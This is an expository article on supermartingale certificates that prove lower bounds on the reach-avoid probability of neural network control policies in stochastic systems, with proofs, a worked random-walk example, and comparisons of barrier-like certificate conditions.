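# Supermartingale certificates for the reach-avoid probability of neural network policies

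## The controlled system and the probability to be bounded

Supermartingale certificates, which come from control theory and formal verification, are functions that an engineer can use to prove that a system subject to random noise does what it should with at least some stated probability. The system may be a vehicle that has to keep its lane or a pole that a motor has to balance. Here a neural network picks the motor commands. It has usually been trained by reinforcement learning, that is, by trial and error against a numerical reward. This training raises the average reward but does not guarantee how rarely the system will end up somewhere dangerous. According to *Training with Hard Constraints* (2026), existing controllers, especially deep networks, often fail to ensure a high probability of arriving safely, and engineers then retrain the controller and try the proof again without clear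 guidance on what to change.

A certificate assigns a number to every state of the system so that the number decreases on average from one step to the next. Once this decrease is verified for all states, a theorem of probability theory gives a guaranteed bound on the reach-avoid probability.

### The system, the policy and the specification

Time runs in steps. At step t the system is in a state xₜ, a short list of numbers such as an angle and a speed. The policy π, here a neural network, reads the state and returns an action uₜ = π(xₜ). Then chance intervenes: nature draws a noise value ωₜ from a fixed probability distribution, and the next state is

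xₜ₊₁ = f(xₜ, uₜ, ωₜ).

The function f gives the dynamics. The policy π is deterministic and memoryless, so once it is fixed, the next state f(x, π(x), ω) depends only on the current state x and the fresh noise ω. The states therefore form a Markov process.

Three sets of states make up the task. The system starts somewhere in the initial set X₀, it should arrive in the target set X_T, and on the way it must not touch the unsafe set X_U. Badings, Koops and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates*, define the reach-avoid probability from a starting state x₀ as

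P(there is a step t with xₜ in X_T, and xₛ lies outside X_U for every s ≤ t).

The policy meets the specification if this probability is at least a threshold p from every state in X₀. The definition sets no deadline, but a run that never reaches the target counts as a failure even if it stays safe. The definition covers a run only up to its first arrival, so a system that reaches the target and crashes ten steps later has succeeded. Ensuring that the system stays in the target requires more than a reach-avoid guarantee.

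Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees*, work with an inverted pendulum that they took from OpenAI Gym, a standard collection of simulated control tasks, and made harder by adding noise. Its state consists of the angle θ from upright and the angular velocity v. With their parameter values put in, one step reads

v′ = 0.9·v + 0.75·sin θ + 8·g(u) + noise,
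θ′ = θ + 0.05·v′ + 0.01·ω₂,

where g cuts the action off at −1 and 1, and ω₂ is one component of the noise. The factor 0.9 is friction. The sine term is gravity, which pushes a leaning pole further over, so the policy has to keep working against it. That policy is a network with two hidden layers of 128 units each.

Both coordinates range over [−0.7, 0.7]. The initial set is the square [−0.3, 0.3]², which contains the target [−0.2, 0.2]². Runs that start in the target succeed immediately, so the bound matters only for the other starting points. The unsafe set has two pieces. One contains angles from 0.6 to 0.7 with velocities from 0 to 0.7, where the pole leans far to one side and is not swinging back, and the other is its mirror image. For p = 0.9, the claim to prove is that from every point of the initial set, the noisy pole reaches the target without first entering the unsafe set, with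 probability at least 0.9.

### Why not simulate, or compute it exactly?

Running the pendulum many times from one starting state only estimates the probability of success from that state. If the true probability were 0.997, 1,000 runs would still all succeed about one time in twenty. More runs reduce the uncertainty but don't eliminate it, and the estimate applies to only one of infinitely many starting states.

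Long time horizons are a further problem. Žikelić and colleagues hold that sampling works only over finite horizons. This is slightly too strict for reach-avoid tasks, since one can stop every run after some number of steps and conservatively count the undecided ones as failures. But for pure safety, where success means never entering the unsafe set, no finite run can demonstrate success. Statistical guarantees for individual steps also weaken as the number of steps grows. If each step is safe with probability at least 0.999, the resulting lower bound for 1,000 steps is only about 0.37. Because this error accumulates, Žikelić and colleagues argue that methods that certify each action statistically and use a backup policy when in doubt do not suit long or infinite horizons.

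Exact calculation fails for a different reason. Write h(x) for the reach-avoid probability from state x. Then h is 1 on the target and 0 on the unsafe set, and everywhere else

h(x) = E[h(f(x, π(x), ω))].

Here E is the expected value, the probability-weighted average over all possible noise values. According to the equation, the chance of success now is the average chance of success one step later. For a system with a thousand states, this would give a thousand linear equations, which a computer can solve quickly. The pendulum has a continuum of states and therefore a continuum of unknowns, and each equation contains an integral of a function that includes a neural network. Chatterjee, Henzinger and colleagues (2023) point out in *A Learner-Verifier Framework for Neural Network Controllers and Certificates of Stochastic Systems* that even for a single given network, it is not known whether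 the average over the noise has a closed-form expression in general. It is still possible to compute a number that provably lies below h(x) for every starting state.

### Supermartingales and Ville's inequality

A roulette player starts with 10 chips and bets one on red at every spin. Of the wheel's 37 pockets, 18 are red, so the player wins a chip with probability 18/37 and loses one with probability 19/37. Whatever the earlier results, the expected number of chips after the next spin is 1/37 less than the current number. The player stops when the chips run out, so the number never drops below zero.

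The player's holding is a supermartingale. In general, a non-negative supermartingale is a sequence of random quantities M₀, M₁, M₂ and so on, none of them negative, with

E[Mₜ₊₁ | everything up to step t] ≤ Mₜ.

The expression on the left is a conditional expectation, the average over what may happen next given the past. The prefix misleads many newcomers, since a supermartingale tends downwards, though single steps may go up, some by a lot. A fair game, in which the two sides are equal, is a martingale and also satisfies the definition.

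The French mathematician Jean Ville proved in 1939 how unlikely a large rise is. For any λ > 0,

P(sup Mₜ ≥ λ) ≤ E[M₀]/λ,

where sup Mₜ is the highest level that the sequence ever attains (strictly, its least upper bound). A player who comes in with 10 chips therefore has at most a 10/100 = 10% chance of ever holding 100.

To prove the inequality, suppose the player leaves the table for good on first holding λ or more. Leaving early cannot make the game favourable, so after n spins the expected holding is still at most E[M₀]. A player who has left by then holds at least λ, and one who is still playing holds at least zero. So λ times the probability of having left by spin n is at most E[M₀]. This is true for every n, and letting n go to infinity gives the inequality. Žikelić and colleagues give the same proof in their appendix.

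Ville's inequality is useful for control for two reasons. First, its bound covers all times at once, even over an unlimited horizon. Markov's inequality gives the same bound for one fixed step, but adding such bounds over many steps soon gives a total above 1, which is useless as a bound on a probability. Second, Ville's inequality requires no knowledge of the game except that the pile falls on average. The 10% bound holds whether the player stakes one chip, half the pile or all of it.

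Because the inequality is so general, its bound can be loose. With one-chip bets, the chance of getting from 10 chips to 100 on this wheel is about 0.3%, while the bound is 10%. In a fair game with one-chip bets the chance is exactly 10%, so no one can tighten the inequality without using more information about the process. Bounds from certificates can be loose for the same reason.

For a controlled system, a function V of the state takes the place of the game. Suppose V is non-negative, is at most 1 on the initial set and at least 20 on the unsafe set, and falls on average at each step. Then V(x₀), V(x₁) and so on form a supermartingale, and the system enters the unsafe set with probability at most 1/20, so it avoids that set with probability at least 0.95. Proving that the system reaches the target also requires the fact that a non-negative supermartingale converges to a finite value with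 probability 1. For example, the one-chip roulette player's holding changes by a whole chip at every spin, so it can converge only to zero, and a player who never leaves goes broke with probability 1.

### Two routes to a proved bound

One way to get a lower bound is to divide the state space into finitely many cells, bound the probabilities of moving between them, and solve the equation for h on the resulting finite model. Žikelić and colleagues wrote in 2022 that in most methods of this type the approximation error accumulates with every step, so the model has to grow with the time horizon, which restricts these methods to fixed finite horizons. The certificate method instead looks for a function V with the properties just described. Its advantage is that every condition on V is local, so the verifier only compares V at a state with the average of V one step later and never follows a trajectory.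 The difficult parts are finding V and checking the comparison at infinitely many states. *Time-Varying Reach-Avoid Control Certificates for Stochastic Systems* (2026) notes that a single neural certificate for all times requires a large network, while the tools that verify networks can handle only simple architectures.

### Where the method comes from

The idea goes back to the 1890s, when Aleksandr Lyapunov proved stability using functions that decrease along every trajectory of a deterministic system. Since the value can only decrease, a system that starts below a given level stays below it. This argument fails for noisy systems, because a random disturbance can raise the value at any time. Harold Kushner's theory of stochastic stability, from the 1960s, requires only that the value decrease on average, and uses the supermartingale inequality to bound the probability that it rises above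 a given level. Verification papers often cite Kushner for the inequality itself or use another name for it. *Unbounded-Time Safety Verification of Stochastic Differential Dynamics* gives the continuous-time version as Doob's supermartingale inequality.

In 2007 Prajna, Jadbabaie and Pappas published a framework of barrier certificates, functions that separate the initial states from the unsafe ones. For stochastic systems, it bounds the probability of ever entering the unsafe set, but it has no target set. Methods for proving that a system reaches a target came from computer science, where a program halting is mathematically the same event as reaching a target set. In 2013 Chakarov and Sankaranarayanan used martingales to analyse programs that make random choices. To prove that such a program halts with probability 1, they looked for a ranking supermartingale, a quantity that falls on average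 by at least a fixed amount at each step until the program stops.

For years, the main difficulty was finding the function. Engineers designed it by hand or used sum-of-squares programming, which searches among polynomials that are sums of squares and hence cannot be negative. Chatterjee and colleagues note that this technique applies only to polynomial systems and scales poorly with the number of dimensions. Neural networks were first used as certificates in deterministic control. In 2021, Abate, Giacobbe and Roy trained networks as ranking supermartingales for probabilistic programs. Lechner, Žikelić, Chatterjee and Henzinger did the same for controlled systems in a paper that appeared at a conference in early 2022, proving that the system reaches its target with probability 1. Later that year, Žikelić and colleagues added the unsafe set and the threshold p, extending the certificate to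 reach-avoid tasks.

The field has since produced many competing conditions, which *Comparative Analysis of Barrier-like Function Methods for Reach-Avoid Verification* (2025) surveys. *Training with Hard Constraints* treats systems in continuous time. The newest work, *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (2026), covers monitoring certificates while the system runs.

### Standing assumptions

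All of this assumes that f and the noise distribution are known. Chatterjee and colleagues write that, in practice, most models are imperfect approximations inferred from data, and that the noise term is there partly to account for this. The guarantee applies only to the model, so if the real motor is weaker or the real gusts are stronger than modelled, it gives no bound for the real pendulum.

The state space has to be compact, meaning closed and bounded, and f has to map it into itself. The pendulum equations above can violate the second condition. From an angle of 0.3 and a velocity of 0.7, with no action and no noise, they give a next velocity of about 0.85, which is outside the box. The model must therefore specify what happens at the edge, for instance by clipping the state to the box or by counting an exit as unsafe, and the certified probability depends on that choice. Badings and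 colleagues also assume that the noise has a compact range. Žikelić and colleagues allow unbounded noise if its components are independent, which their method of bounding averages requires. Both papers require the sets to be measurable so that the probabilities are well defined.

The last assumption is Lipschitz continuity. A function g has Lipschitz constant L if

‖g(x) − g(x′)‖ ≤ L·‖x − x′‖

for all x and x′, so that its output never changes by more than L per unit change of input. Distances here are sums of absolute coordinate differences. The gravity term 0.75·sin θ, for example, has Lipschitz constant 0.75, because the slope of the sine never exceeds 1. The constant matters because a computer can evaluate a certificate only at finitely many points. If V has Lipschitz constant 20, then a value computed at one state is correct to within 0.02 for every state at a distance of up to 0.001.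 A larger constant means that the verifier needs more points. For neural networks the smallest valid constant is intractable to compute exactly, as Badings and colleagues remind their readers, so verifiers work with upper bounds, often loose ones.

Žikelić and colleagues infer that the policy and the certificate are Lipschitz because both are continuous on a compact set. This inference is wrong in general, since the square root is continuous on [0, 1] but its slope is unbounded near zero. The error does not affect their results, because they assume that f is Lipschitz, and networks with the activation functions they use (ReLU and softplus, whose slopes never exceed 1) are Lipschitz. For a policy of some other form, the property needs its own proof. Badings and colleagues assume it.

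## How a reach-avoid supermartingale proves a lower bound

Ville's inequality bounds the probability of entering the unsafe set, but it does not show that the system reaches the target, because a function can satisfy the condition of never rising on average even if the system never moves. Žikelić and colleagues prove both parts of the guarantee with a single function, the reach-avoid supermartingale (RASM), which must fall on average by at least a fixed amount at each step.

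### The four conditions

Write λ for 1/(1−p), so that λ is 10 for a threshold of 0.9 and 100 for a threshold of 0.99. A RASM is a continuous function V of the state that satisfies four conditions:

1. Non-negativity: V(x) ≥ 0 at every state x.
2. Initial condition: V(x) ≤ 1 at every state in X₀.
3. Safety condition: V(x) ≥ λ at every state in X_U.
4. Expected decrease condition: there is one number ε > 0 such that E[V(f(x, π(x), ω))] ≤ V(x) − ε at every state x outside the target with V(x) < λ.

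The original definition also requires the decrease where V(x) equals λ. Badings and colleagues leave that case out, and the proof does not use it.

For the pendulum with p = 0.9, V has to be at most 1 on the square where runs start and at least 10 in the two corners where the pole leans too far. A run can therefore crash only after V has grown at least tenfold, even though V tends to decrease. The 1 in the initial condition is a convention, because the probability bound depends only on the ratio between the highest initial value and the lowest unsafe value.

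The expected decrease condition does not apply in the target, where the run has already succeeded, or in states where V is at least λ, where the run already counts as a failure in the proof. The policy can do anything in these two regions without affecting the guarantee. Everywhere else, V must be at least ε, because its expected next value is nonnegative and must be at least ε below its current value. V can therefore be zero only in the target.

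### The proof

Fix a starting state x₀ in X₀. The sequence V(x₀), V(x₁), … need not remain a supermartingale, since V may rise on average once the system has reached the target or V has reached λ. Žikelić and colleagues therefore use a stopped version, Mₜ, which equals V(xₜ) until one of these events happens. If the system reaches the target before V reaches λ, Mₜ drops to 0 and stays there. If V reaches λ first, Mₜ equals λ from then on. Every unsafe state has V ≥ λ, so Mₜ ends at λ on every run that enters the unsafe set before the target. Mₜ also ends at λ on some runs that never enter the unsafe set, and the proof counts these as failures.

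Mₜ is a supermartingale. Once it has stopped, it is constant. Before that, the average of V(xₜ₊₁) is at most V(xₜ) − ε by the expected decrease condition, and the past gives no further information because the noise is fresh at every step. Stopping can only lower the value: in the target M is 0 while V is at least 0, and above the level M is λ while V is at least λ. Hence, for an undecided run,

E[Mₜ₊₁ | everything up to step t] ≤ Mₜ − ε.

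The next step is to show that every run gets decided. A non-negative supermartingale converges with probability 1, but convergence alone would allow M to settle at, say, 0.4 while the system idles halfway to the target. The fixed decrease rules this out. Each undecided step lowers the expected value of M by at least ε. M starts at V(x₀) or lower and never goes below zero, so the expected falls can add up to at most V(x₀). If T is the number of steps until the run is decided, then

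E[T] ≤ V(x₀)/ε.

A random time with a finite mean is finite with probability 1, so this count proves without the convergence theorem that M ends at 0 or at λ. In their appendix, Žikelić and colleagues write the bound as E[T] ≤ V(x₀), which is wrong because it omits the division by ε. The error doesn't affect the theorem, which needs only a finite mean.

Ville's inequality finishes the argument. It gives

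P(M ever reaches λ) ≤ V(x₀)/λ ≤ 1/λ = 1 − p,

where the second inequality is the initial condition. With the remaining probability, at least p, M ends at 0. That happens only if the system reached the target while V was below λ throughout, and so without entering the unsafe set.

The initial condition enters only in the last line, so the same V gives the bound 1 − (1−p)·V(x) for every other starting state x. The bound is negative, and so useless, where V(x) is above λ.

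The argument carries over to other kinds of system. *Reach-Avoid Certificates for Contact-based Stochastic Hybrid Systems* (2026) applies it to systems whose controller acts at moments of contact. Its proof first rules out runs with infinitely many contacts in a finite time, then shows that a frozen copy of V is a bounded supermartingale and that the run leaves the undecided region in finite expected time.

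### A walk on eleven states

A small example lets us compare the proved bound with the true probability. A walker moves on the integers 0 to 10, starting at 2. Each step goes down by one with probability 0.7 and up by one with probability 0.3. These probabilities already account for the policy. The target is 0, the unsafe state is 10, and the walker stops at either. Every function on this finite set of states is continuous, and the average over the noise has only two terms.

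Try V(x) = x/2. It is non-negative, and V(2) = 1. From any state between 1 and 9 the expected next value is

0.7·(x−1)/2 + 0.3·(x+1)/2 = x/2 − 0.2,

so ε = 0.2. At the unsafe state V is 5. Setting λ = 5 gives p = 0.8, so the walker reaches 0 before 10 with probability at least 0.8. (Under the original definition the decrease would also have to hold at state 10, where the walker no longer moves. The same V then proves every threshold below 0.8, which comes to the same thing.)

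Now try V(x) = 2^(x−2). Again V(2) = 1. A step down halves V and a step up doubles it, so the expected next value is

0.7·V/2 + 0.3·2V = 0.95·V.

The value falls by 5% on average. The smallest value outside the target is V(1) = 1/2, so the fall is never less than ε = 0.025. At the unsafe state V is 2⁸ = 256, and the proved bound is 1 − 1/256 ≈ 0.9961. (A fall by a constant factor is also the basis of the multiplicative condition that *Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees* (2023) uses in place of the fixed ε.)

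The exact value comes from the gambler's-ruin formula. Let q(x) be the probability of hitting 10 before 0 from state x. Then q(0) = 0, q(10) = 1, and in between

q(x) = 0.7·q(x−1) + 0.3·q(x+1).

Both the constant function and (7/3)^x solve this equation, 7/3 being 0.7/0.3. The combination with the right end values is

q(x) = ((7/3)^x − 1) / ((7/3)^10 − 1).

For x = 2, the failure probability is 4.444/4782.7 ≈ 0.00093, so the reach-avoid probability is about 0.9991. The function x/2 gives an upper bound of 0.2 on the failure probability, about 215 times the actual value, while 2^(x−2) gives 0.0039, about four times the actual value.

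The gap arises because Ville's inequality leaves out the expected falls in V during the run. For example, V = x/2 starts at 1, and its expected value at the end of the run is 1 minus the sum of the expected falls. The walk lasts 4.98 steps on average and V falls by 0.2 per step in expectation, so the falls add up to 0.995. The remainder, about 0.00465, is the failure probability times 5, the value of V at state 10. Dividing by 5 gives 0.00093, the exact answer. The bound from Ville's inequality is larger because it is computed as if the whole initial value might end up at state 10.

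With V = 2^(x−2), the falls in V account for only 0.51 of the initial value. Another 0.25 remains at the target, because V(0) is 1/4 rather than 0. The other 0.24 or so is at state 10, and dividing it by V(10) = 256 again gives the true failure probability.

Both losses can be reduced. Subtracting a constant so that V is zero at the target gives (2^x − 1)/3, which is 341 at state 10. Replacing the base 2 with a base closer to 7/3 reduces the falls. The expected next value of b^x is (0.7/b + 0.3·b)·b^x, and the factor in brackets is below 1 exactly when 1 < b < 7/3.

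| V(x) | V(10) | Proved reach-avoid probability | ε | Bound on the mean number of steps, V(2)/ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x/2 | 5 | 0.80000 | 0.2 | 5 |
| 2^(x−2) | 256 | 0.99609 | 0.025 | 40 |
| (2^x − 1)/3 | 341 | 0.99707 | 0.033 | 30 |
| (2.3^x − 1)/4.29 | 965 | 0.99896 | 0.003 | 330 |
| Exact value | | 0.99907 | | 4.98 |

As b approaches 7/3, the bound approaches the exact probability and ε goes to zero. At b = 7/3, V would be q(x)/q(2), which does not fall on average and so is not a RASM. So for this walk, a RASM exists for every threshold below the exact probability.

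The order is reversed in the last column, where x/2 gives a nearly perfect bound on the duration despite giving by far the worst probability. (The bound as misprinted in the appendix would be one step, but the walker needs at least two to get from 2 to 0.) The walk and the policy are the same in every row, yet the guarantee ranges from 0.8 to 0.999 depending on the shape of V. A certified probability depends on both the policy and the certificate, so one shouldn't rank two policies by their certified probabilities alone.

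### Dropping a condition

Each of the four conditions is necessary, and the walk shows why for most of them. Any claim above 0.99907 is false there.

Without non-negativity, V(x) = 1 + 1000·(x−2) would qualify. It is 1 at the start, falls by 400 per step on average and is 8,001 at state 10, so it would wrongly prove a lower bound of 0.99987. The proof fails because V is far below zero at states 0 and 1. As with a gambler who has unlimited credit, many moderate losses can balance a rare enormous win, so a falling average no longer limits how often the win occurs.

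Without the initial condition, one could multiply x/2 by 1,000. The value at state 10 would then be 5,000, and the claimed lower bound would be 0.9998. Dividing 5,000 by the starting value, which is now 1,000, restores the valid bound of 0.8.

To see what the safety condition does, suppose the walk instead steps back from 10 to 9 and continues. The function x/2 still falls by at least 0.2 everywhere outside the target, so without the safety condition it would pass for any p below 1. The changed walk reaches 0 with probability 1, but about one run in 1,100 visits 10 first.

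The expected decrease condition needs a single ε > 0 that works for all states. If ε were 0, a walker who never moves would satisfy every condition with V = x/2, and the proof would give a lower bound of 0.8 even though the walker never reaches the target. A positive decrease at every state is not enough either if its size can shrink towards 0. For example, suppose the state is a number in [0, 1] that halves at each step, and the target is the single point 0. Then V(x) = x falls at every step, by ever smaller amounts, but a state that starts above 0 never reaches 0.

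The theorem also assumes that the system never leaves the set on which V is defined, since otherwise the expected next value is undefined. According to *Comparative Analysis of Barrier-like Function Methods for Reach-Avoid Verification*, the only such set for many systems is the whole space, and the remedy is to extend V beyond its original domain with values of at least λ.

### Barrier functions, ranking supermartingales and p = 1

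Two older certificates are limiting cases of the RASM. One is the stochastic barrier function of Prajna, Jadbabaie and Pappas, whose conditions are the RASM conditions with no target and ε = 0. V may then stay constant on average, so the system can remain in one region forever, which is acceptable if the task is only to stay safe.

When the target is empty and p > 0, ε must be 0, although Žikelić and colleagues present this as only one possible setting. If ε were positive, the counting argument from the proof would imply that the certificate reaches the level λ with probability 1, but Ville's inequality limits that probability to at most 1 − p.

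If there is no unsafe set, the safety condition disappears, and one can require the decrease by ε at every state outside the target, without a level λ. V is then a ranking supermartingale, and by the counting argument the system reaches the target in at most V(x₀)/ε steps on average. A ranking supermartingale therefore cannot exist when the mean time is infinite, even if the system reaches the target with probability 1. One example is a walk on the non-negative integers that moves up or down by one on a fair coin toss, with 0 as the target.

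A ranking supermartingale trained without regard to the unsafe set can give a weaker safety bound than a RASM trained on all the conditions together. Žikelić and colleagues used such a ranking supermartingale as a baseline, rescaling it so that it was non-negative and at most 1 on the initial set, and taking its smallest value on the unsafe set as λ. On the pendulum the baseline gave a bound of 47.9%, against 92.1% for the RASM. On a two-dimensional linear system with limited control inputs, the bounds were 83.4% and 93.3%. On a task of steering between two obstacles, the baseline failed and the RASM reached 90.4%. The two methods may have ended with different policies, which may account for part of the gap. Still, the table for the walk shows the same pattern, with x/2 being an excellent ranking function but giving a poor safety bound.

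A RASM can never prove p = 1 when there is an unsafe set, even if the policy succeeds with probability 1. The level 1/(1−p) would be infinite, and a continuous function on a compact set has a finite maximum. The barrier functions in *Supermartingale Certificates for Parametric MDPs* (2026), which deals with decision processes whose transition probabilities depend on unknown parameters, are also restricted to p below 1. For p = 1, that paper suggests requiring the system to stay safe under every possible outcome of the noise, which is stronger than safety with probability 1, and using a classical barrier function without probabilities. This requirement is often impossible to meet when the noise is unbounded.

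### When the search finds no certificate

The theorem proves that the bound holds if a RASM exists, but it does not prove the converse. A failed search may mean that the policy misses the threshold, that training did not find a certificate that exists, or that the verifier was too coarse to confirm one that training found.

Žikelić and colleagues ran into this with policies that they had pre-trained for 20 rounds of reinforcement learning, compared with 100 in their main experiment. When they kept the policy fixed and trained only V, the search timed out on all three tasks. When they trained the policy as well, they certified reach-avoid probabilities of at least 96.7% on the linear system and 80.9% on the obstacle task, but again found no certificate for the pendulum. They describe the starting policies as unsafe, which may well be true, but the timeouts don't show how often those policies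 fail. The algorithm correctly returns "Unknown" in this case.

An experiment in *Comparative Analysis of Barrier-like Function Methods for Reach-Avoid Verification* shows how misleading a failed search can be. The system there has two coordinates and no controller left to choose:

x′ = 0.6·x + 0.05·y + 0.01·θ₁,
y′ = 0.6·y + 0.005·θ₂,

with noise values θ₁ and θ₂ between −1 and 1. Runs start with x between 0.1 and 0.15 in absolute value and y at most 0.1. The target is the square [−0.1, 0.1]², and both coordinates have to stay within 0.6 of zero. The researchers limited the search to ten rounds. With a small network, two hidden layers of four units each, they found no RASM for p = 0.8. With eight units in each layer they found one in about half a minute.

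In this case one can work out the true probability by hand. After one step |x| is at most 0.6·0.15 + 0.05·0.1 + 0.01 = 0.105 and |y| is at most 0.065. After a second step |x| is below 0.08 and |y| is below 0.05. So for any noise, the system reaches the target within two steps and never comes near the unsafe region. The reach-avoid probability is exactly 1, but the search with the smaller network still couldn't certify 0.8. To show that a policy misses its threshold, one has to prove an upper bound on the reach-avoid probability.

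## Other certificate conditions and how tight they are

When a search for a RASM fails, one of several other kinds of certificate might still work. They differ in how close their bound can come to the true probability and in how hard the functions are to find. *Comparative Analysis of Barrier-like Function Methods for Reach-Avoid Verification* (Zhipeng Cao, Peixin Wang and colleagues, December 2025) compares the main ones.

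In the formulas below, x′ = f(x, π(x), ω) is the state one step after x. A state is undecided if it lies in neither the target set nor the unsafe set.

### A barrier function paired with a ranking supermartingale

For the walk on eleven states, x/2 was an excellent proof of arrival and a poor proof of safety. The paired condition therefore uses one function for each job. The first, h₁, handles safety:

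- h₁(x) ≥ 0 at every state, h₁(x) ≥ 1 on X_U, and h₁(x) ≤ 1 − p on X₀;
- E[h₁(x′)] ≤ h₁(x) at every safe state, including those in the target.

The second, h₂, handles arrival:

- h₂(x) ≥ 0 at every state;
- E[h₂(x′)] ≤ h₂(x) − ε at every undecided state, for some fixed ε > 0.

By Ville's inequality, a run enters the unsafe set with probability at most h₁(x₀) ≤ 1 − p. A run that stays safe eventually reaches the target because h₂ keeps falling.

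On the walk, we can choose h₁ = q, the exact failure probability, and h₂(x) = x, which falls by 0.4 per step on average. Both satisfy their conditions, and together they prove a bound equal to the exact reach-avoid probability, 0.99907, which a RASM can only approach.

The pair is weak because h₁ must not rise on average even at states in the target. It therefore bounds the probability of staying safe forever, which can be far smaller than the reach-avoid probability. Cao and colleagues give the example x′ = g(x) + noise, with Gaussian noise and a bounded safe set. Gaussian noise is unbounded, so it eventually pushes the system out of the safe set. The probability of staying safe forever is then 0, and the pair proves nothing about the reach-avoid probability.

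For example, suppose a controller returns the state to 0 at every step, and noise with standard deviation 0.25 then displaces it. Let the safe set be [−1, 1], the target [−0.5, 0.5] and the initial state 0.8. At each step the state lands in the target with probability 0.9545 and outside the safe set with probability 0.0000633, so the reach-avoid probability is 0.9545/(0.9545 + 0.0000633), or about 0.99993. But the system eventually leaves the safe set with probability 1, after about 15,800 steps on average. Since h₁ is at least 1 on exit and cannot increase on average before then, h₁(0.8) must be at least 1, and the proved bound is 0.

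A RASM avoids this problem here because its decrease condition doesn't apply inside the target. Let V be 0 in the target, 1 in the rest of the safe set and 15,000 outside the safe set, with steep ramps to keep it continuous. The expected next value is then about 0.9955 from every state, so V decreases in expectation wherever the condition requires it, and the proved bound is 1 − 1/15,000, again about 0.99993.

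The pair works well when the system stays in the target once it arrives. A halted program is the standard example, and researchers who analyse probabilistic programs often use the pair.

### A multiplicative decrease and its extra factor

In *Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees*, Žikelić, Lechner, Verma and others get a better bound out of the RASM itself. Their multiplicative RASM keeps the non-negativity, initial and safety conditions, with V ≥ λ on the unsafe set. It also requires V(x) ≥ δ for some δ > 0 at every state outside the target, and it replaces the fixed fall ε by a fixed percentage:

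E[V(x′)] ≤ γ·V(x), with γ < 1, at every state outside the target with V(x) ≤ λ.

The same functions satisfy the additive and multiplicative definitions. When V is at most λ, a decrease of ε is at least the fraction ε/λ of V, so an additive RASM is multiplicative with γ = 1 − ε/λ. Conversely, V is at least δ outside the target, so multiplying it by γ decreases it by at least (1−γ)·δ. The gain comes from the proof, which now uses the time a failure takes.

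Let Yₜ = V(xₜ)/γᵗ. Dividing by γᵗ exactly offsets the guaranteed decrease, so Y is still a non-negative supermartingale as long as the run is undecided, and it starts at V(x₀) ≤ 1. Suppose that V needs at least N steps to climb to λ. Then Y is at least λ/γᴺ when V gets there, and Ville's inequality gives

reach-avoid probability ≥ 1 − γᴺ/λ.

(The published proof freezes Y at its last value before V reaches λ, which is one step too early for this argument. Freezing it at the crossing itself repairs the proof.)

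In the walk, V = 2^(x−2) has γ = 0.95, and the walker needs at least 8 steps to get from 2 to 10. The bound on the failure probability shrinks from 1/256 to 0.95⁸/256. The other functions from the earlier table improve as well:

| V(x) | γ | 1 − 1/λ | 1 − γ⁸/λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| x/2 | 0.9556 | 0.80000 | 0.86098 |
| 2^(x−2) | 0.95 | 0.99609 | 0.99741 |
| (2^x − 1)/3 | 0.9499 | 0.99707 | 0.99806 |
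| (2.3^x − 1)/4.29 | 0.9943 | 0.99896 | 0.99901 |
| Exact value | | 0.99907 | 0.99907 |

The factor helps most where V falls quickly, and it adds little once the plain bound is nearly exact.

The published theorem computes N from the certificate. If V has Lipschitz constant L and the state moves by at most Δ per step, then V rises by at most L·Δ per step, and N is (λ−1)/(L·Δ) rounded down. For x/2 this gives the correct value, 8. For 2^(x−2), L comes from the steepest step, from 128 to 256, and the formula gives N = 1. The resulting bound is only 0.99629, so it is better to count the steps directly when possible.

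The paper illustrates its bound with a task of steering through nine rooms, with γ = 0.99, L = 5 and Δ = 0.1. For λ = 10, 100 and 1,000 the published bounds are 0.918, 0.99866 and 0.99999, while the plain bounds are 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999. (The published figures use N rounded up to 2λ. With N = 18, the correct value for λ = 10, the first bound is 0.917.) The paper concludes that the new bound is exponentially tighter in λ, which is true only if L stays fixed as λ grows. L cannot stay fixed here, because the rooms fill a square of side 3, in which no two points are more than 6 apart. A function with L = 5 therefore varies by at most 30 and cannot rise from 1 to 100.

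More generally, V must rise from 1 to λ over the distance between the initial and unsafe sets, so L is at least (λ−1) divided by that distance. N is therefore at most that distance divided by Δ, however large λ is. In the nine rooms, N is at most 60 steps and 0.99⁶⁰ is about 0.55, so the extra factor can cut the bound on the failure probability by at most 45%.

### Relaxing the equation for the exact probability

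Replacing the equalities in the equations for the exact reach-avoid probability h with inequalities gives a condition on a single function v:

- v(x) ≥ p on X₀, v(x) ≤ 1 on X_T, and v(x) ≤ 0 on X_U;
- v(x) ≤ E[v(x′)] at every undecided state.

Along a run, v never decreases in expectation until the run succeeds or fails. It is then at most 1 if the run succeeded and at most 0 if it failed, so v(x₀) is at most the probability of success.

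This argument works only if every run is eventually decided. Bai Xue shows in *Sufficient and Necessary Barrier-like Conditions for Safety and Reach-avoid Verification* (2024) that if the system, starting from any undecided state, leaves the undecided states with probability 1, then such a v exists exactly when the reach-avoid probability is at least p on all of X₀. Necessity is easy because h itself satisfies every condition. Without the assumption that the system leaves the undecided states, the condition is unsound, since a system that never moves would satisfy it, just as it would satisfy the RASM conditions with ε = 0.

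The function v must also be bounded, but Cao and colleagues leave out the word "bounded" when they restate the theorem. Suppose a system fails with probability one half at each step and otherwise moves to a state where v is twice as large. Then v never falls on average, and its initial value can be arbitrarily high, even though the system never reaches the target.

Any paired certificate gives a v, 1 − h₁, and its h₂ proves the assumption about leaving the undecided states. So whenever a pair exists, the best v gives a bound at least as high as the pair's. In the example with Gaussian noise, no pair helps, but the assumption holds and v = h proves the exact probability.

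Xue also has a version that needs no assumption about the system. It multiplies the right-hand side by a discount factor κ between 0 and 1:

h(x) ≤ κ·E[h(x′)] at every undecided state,

with the other conditions unchanged and h bounded on the safe set. Runs that are still undecided after t steps now contribute at most κᵗ times the maximum of h, which vanishes as t grows. In return, the condition undervalues late arrivals, because a run that reaches the target after τ steps counts only as κ^τ. The best provable bound is the average of κ^τ over all runs, with failures counted as zero. For the walk this is 0.952 with κ = 0.99, 0.994 with κ = 0.999 and 0.9986 with κ = 0.9999, against a true value of 0.99907.

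As κ approaches 1, this average approaches the true probability. So for a single starting state, every threshold strictly below the true probability has a certificate for some κ. This completeness result is the converse that the RASM theorem lacks. It extends to finitely many starting states, since the largest of their individual κ values works for all of them.

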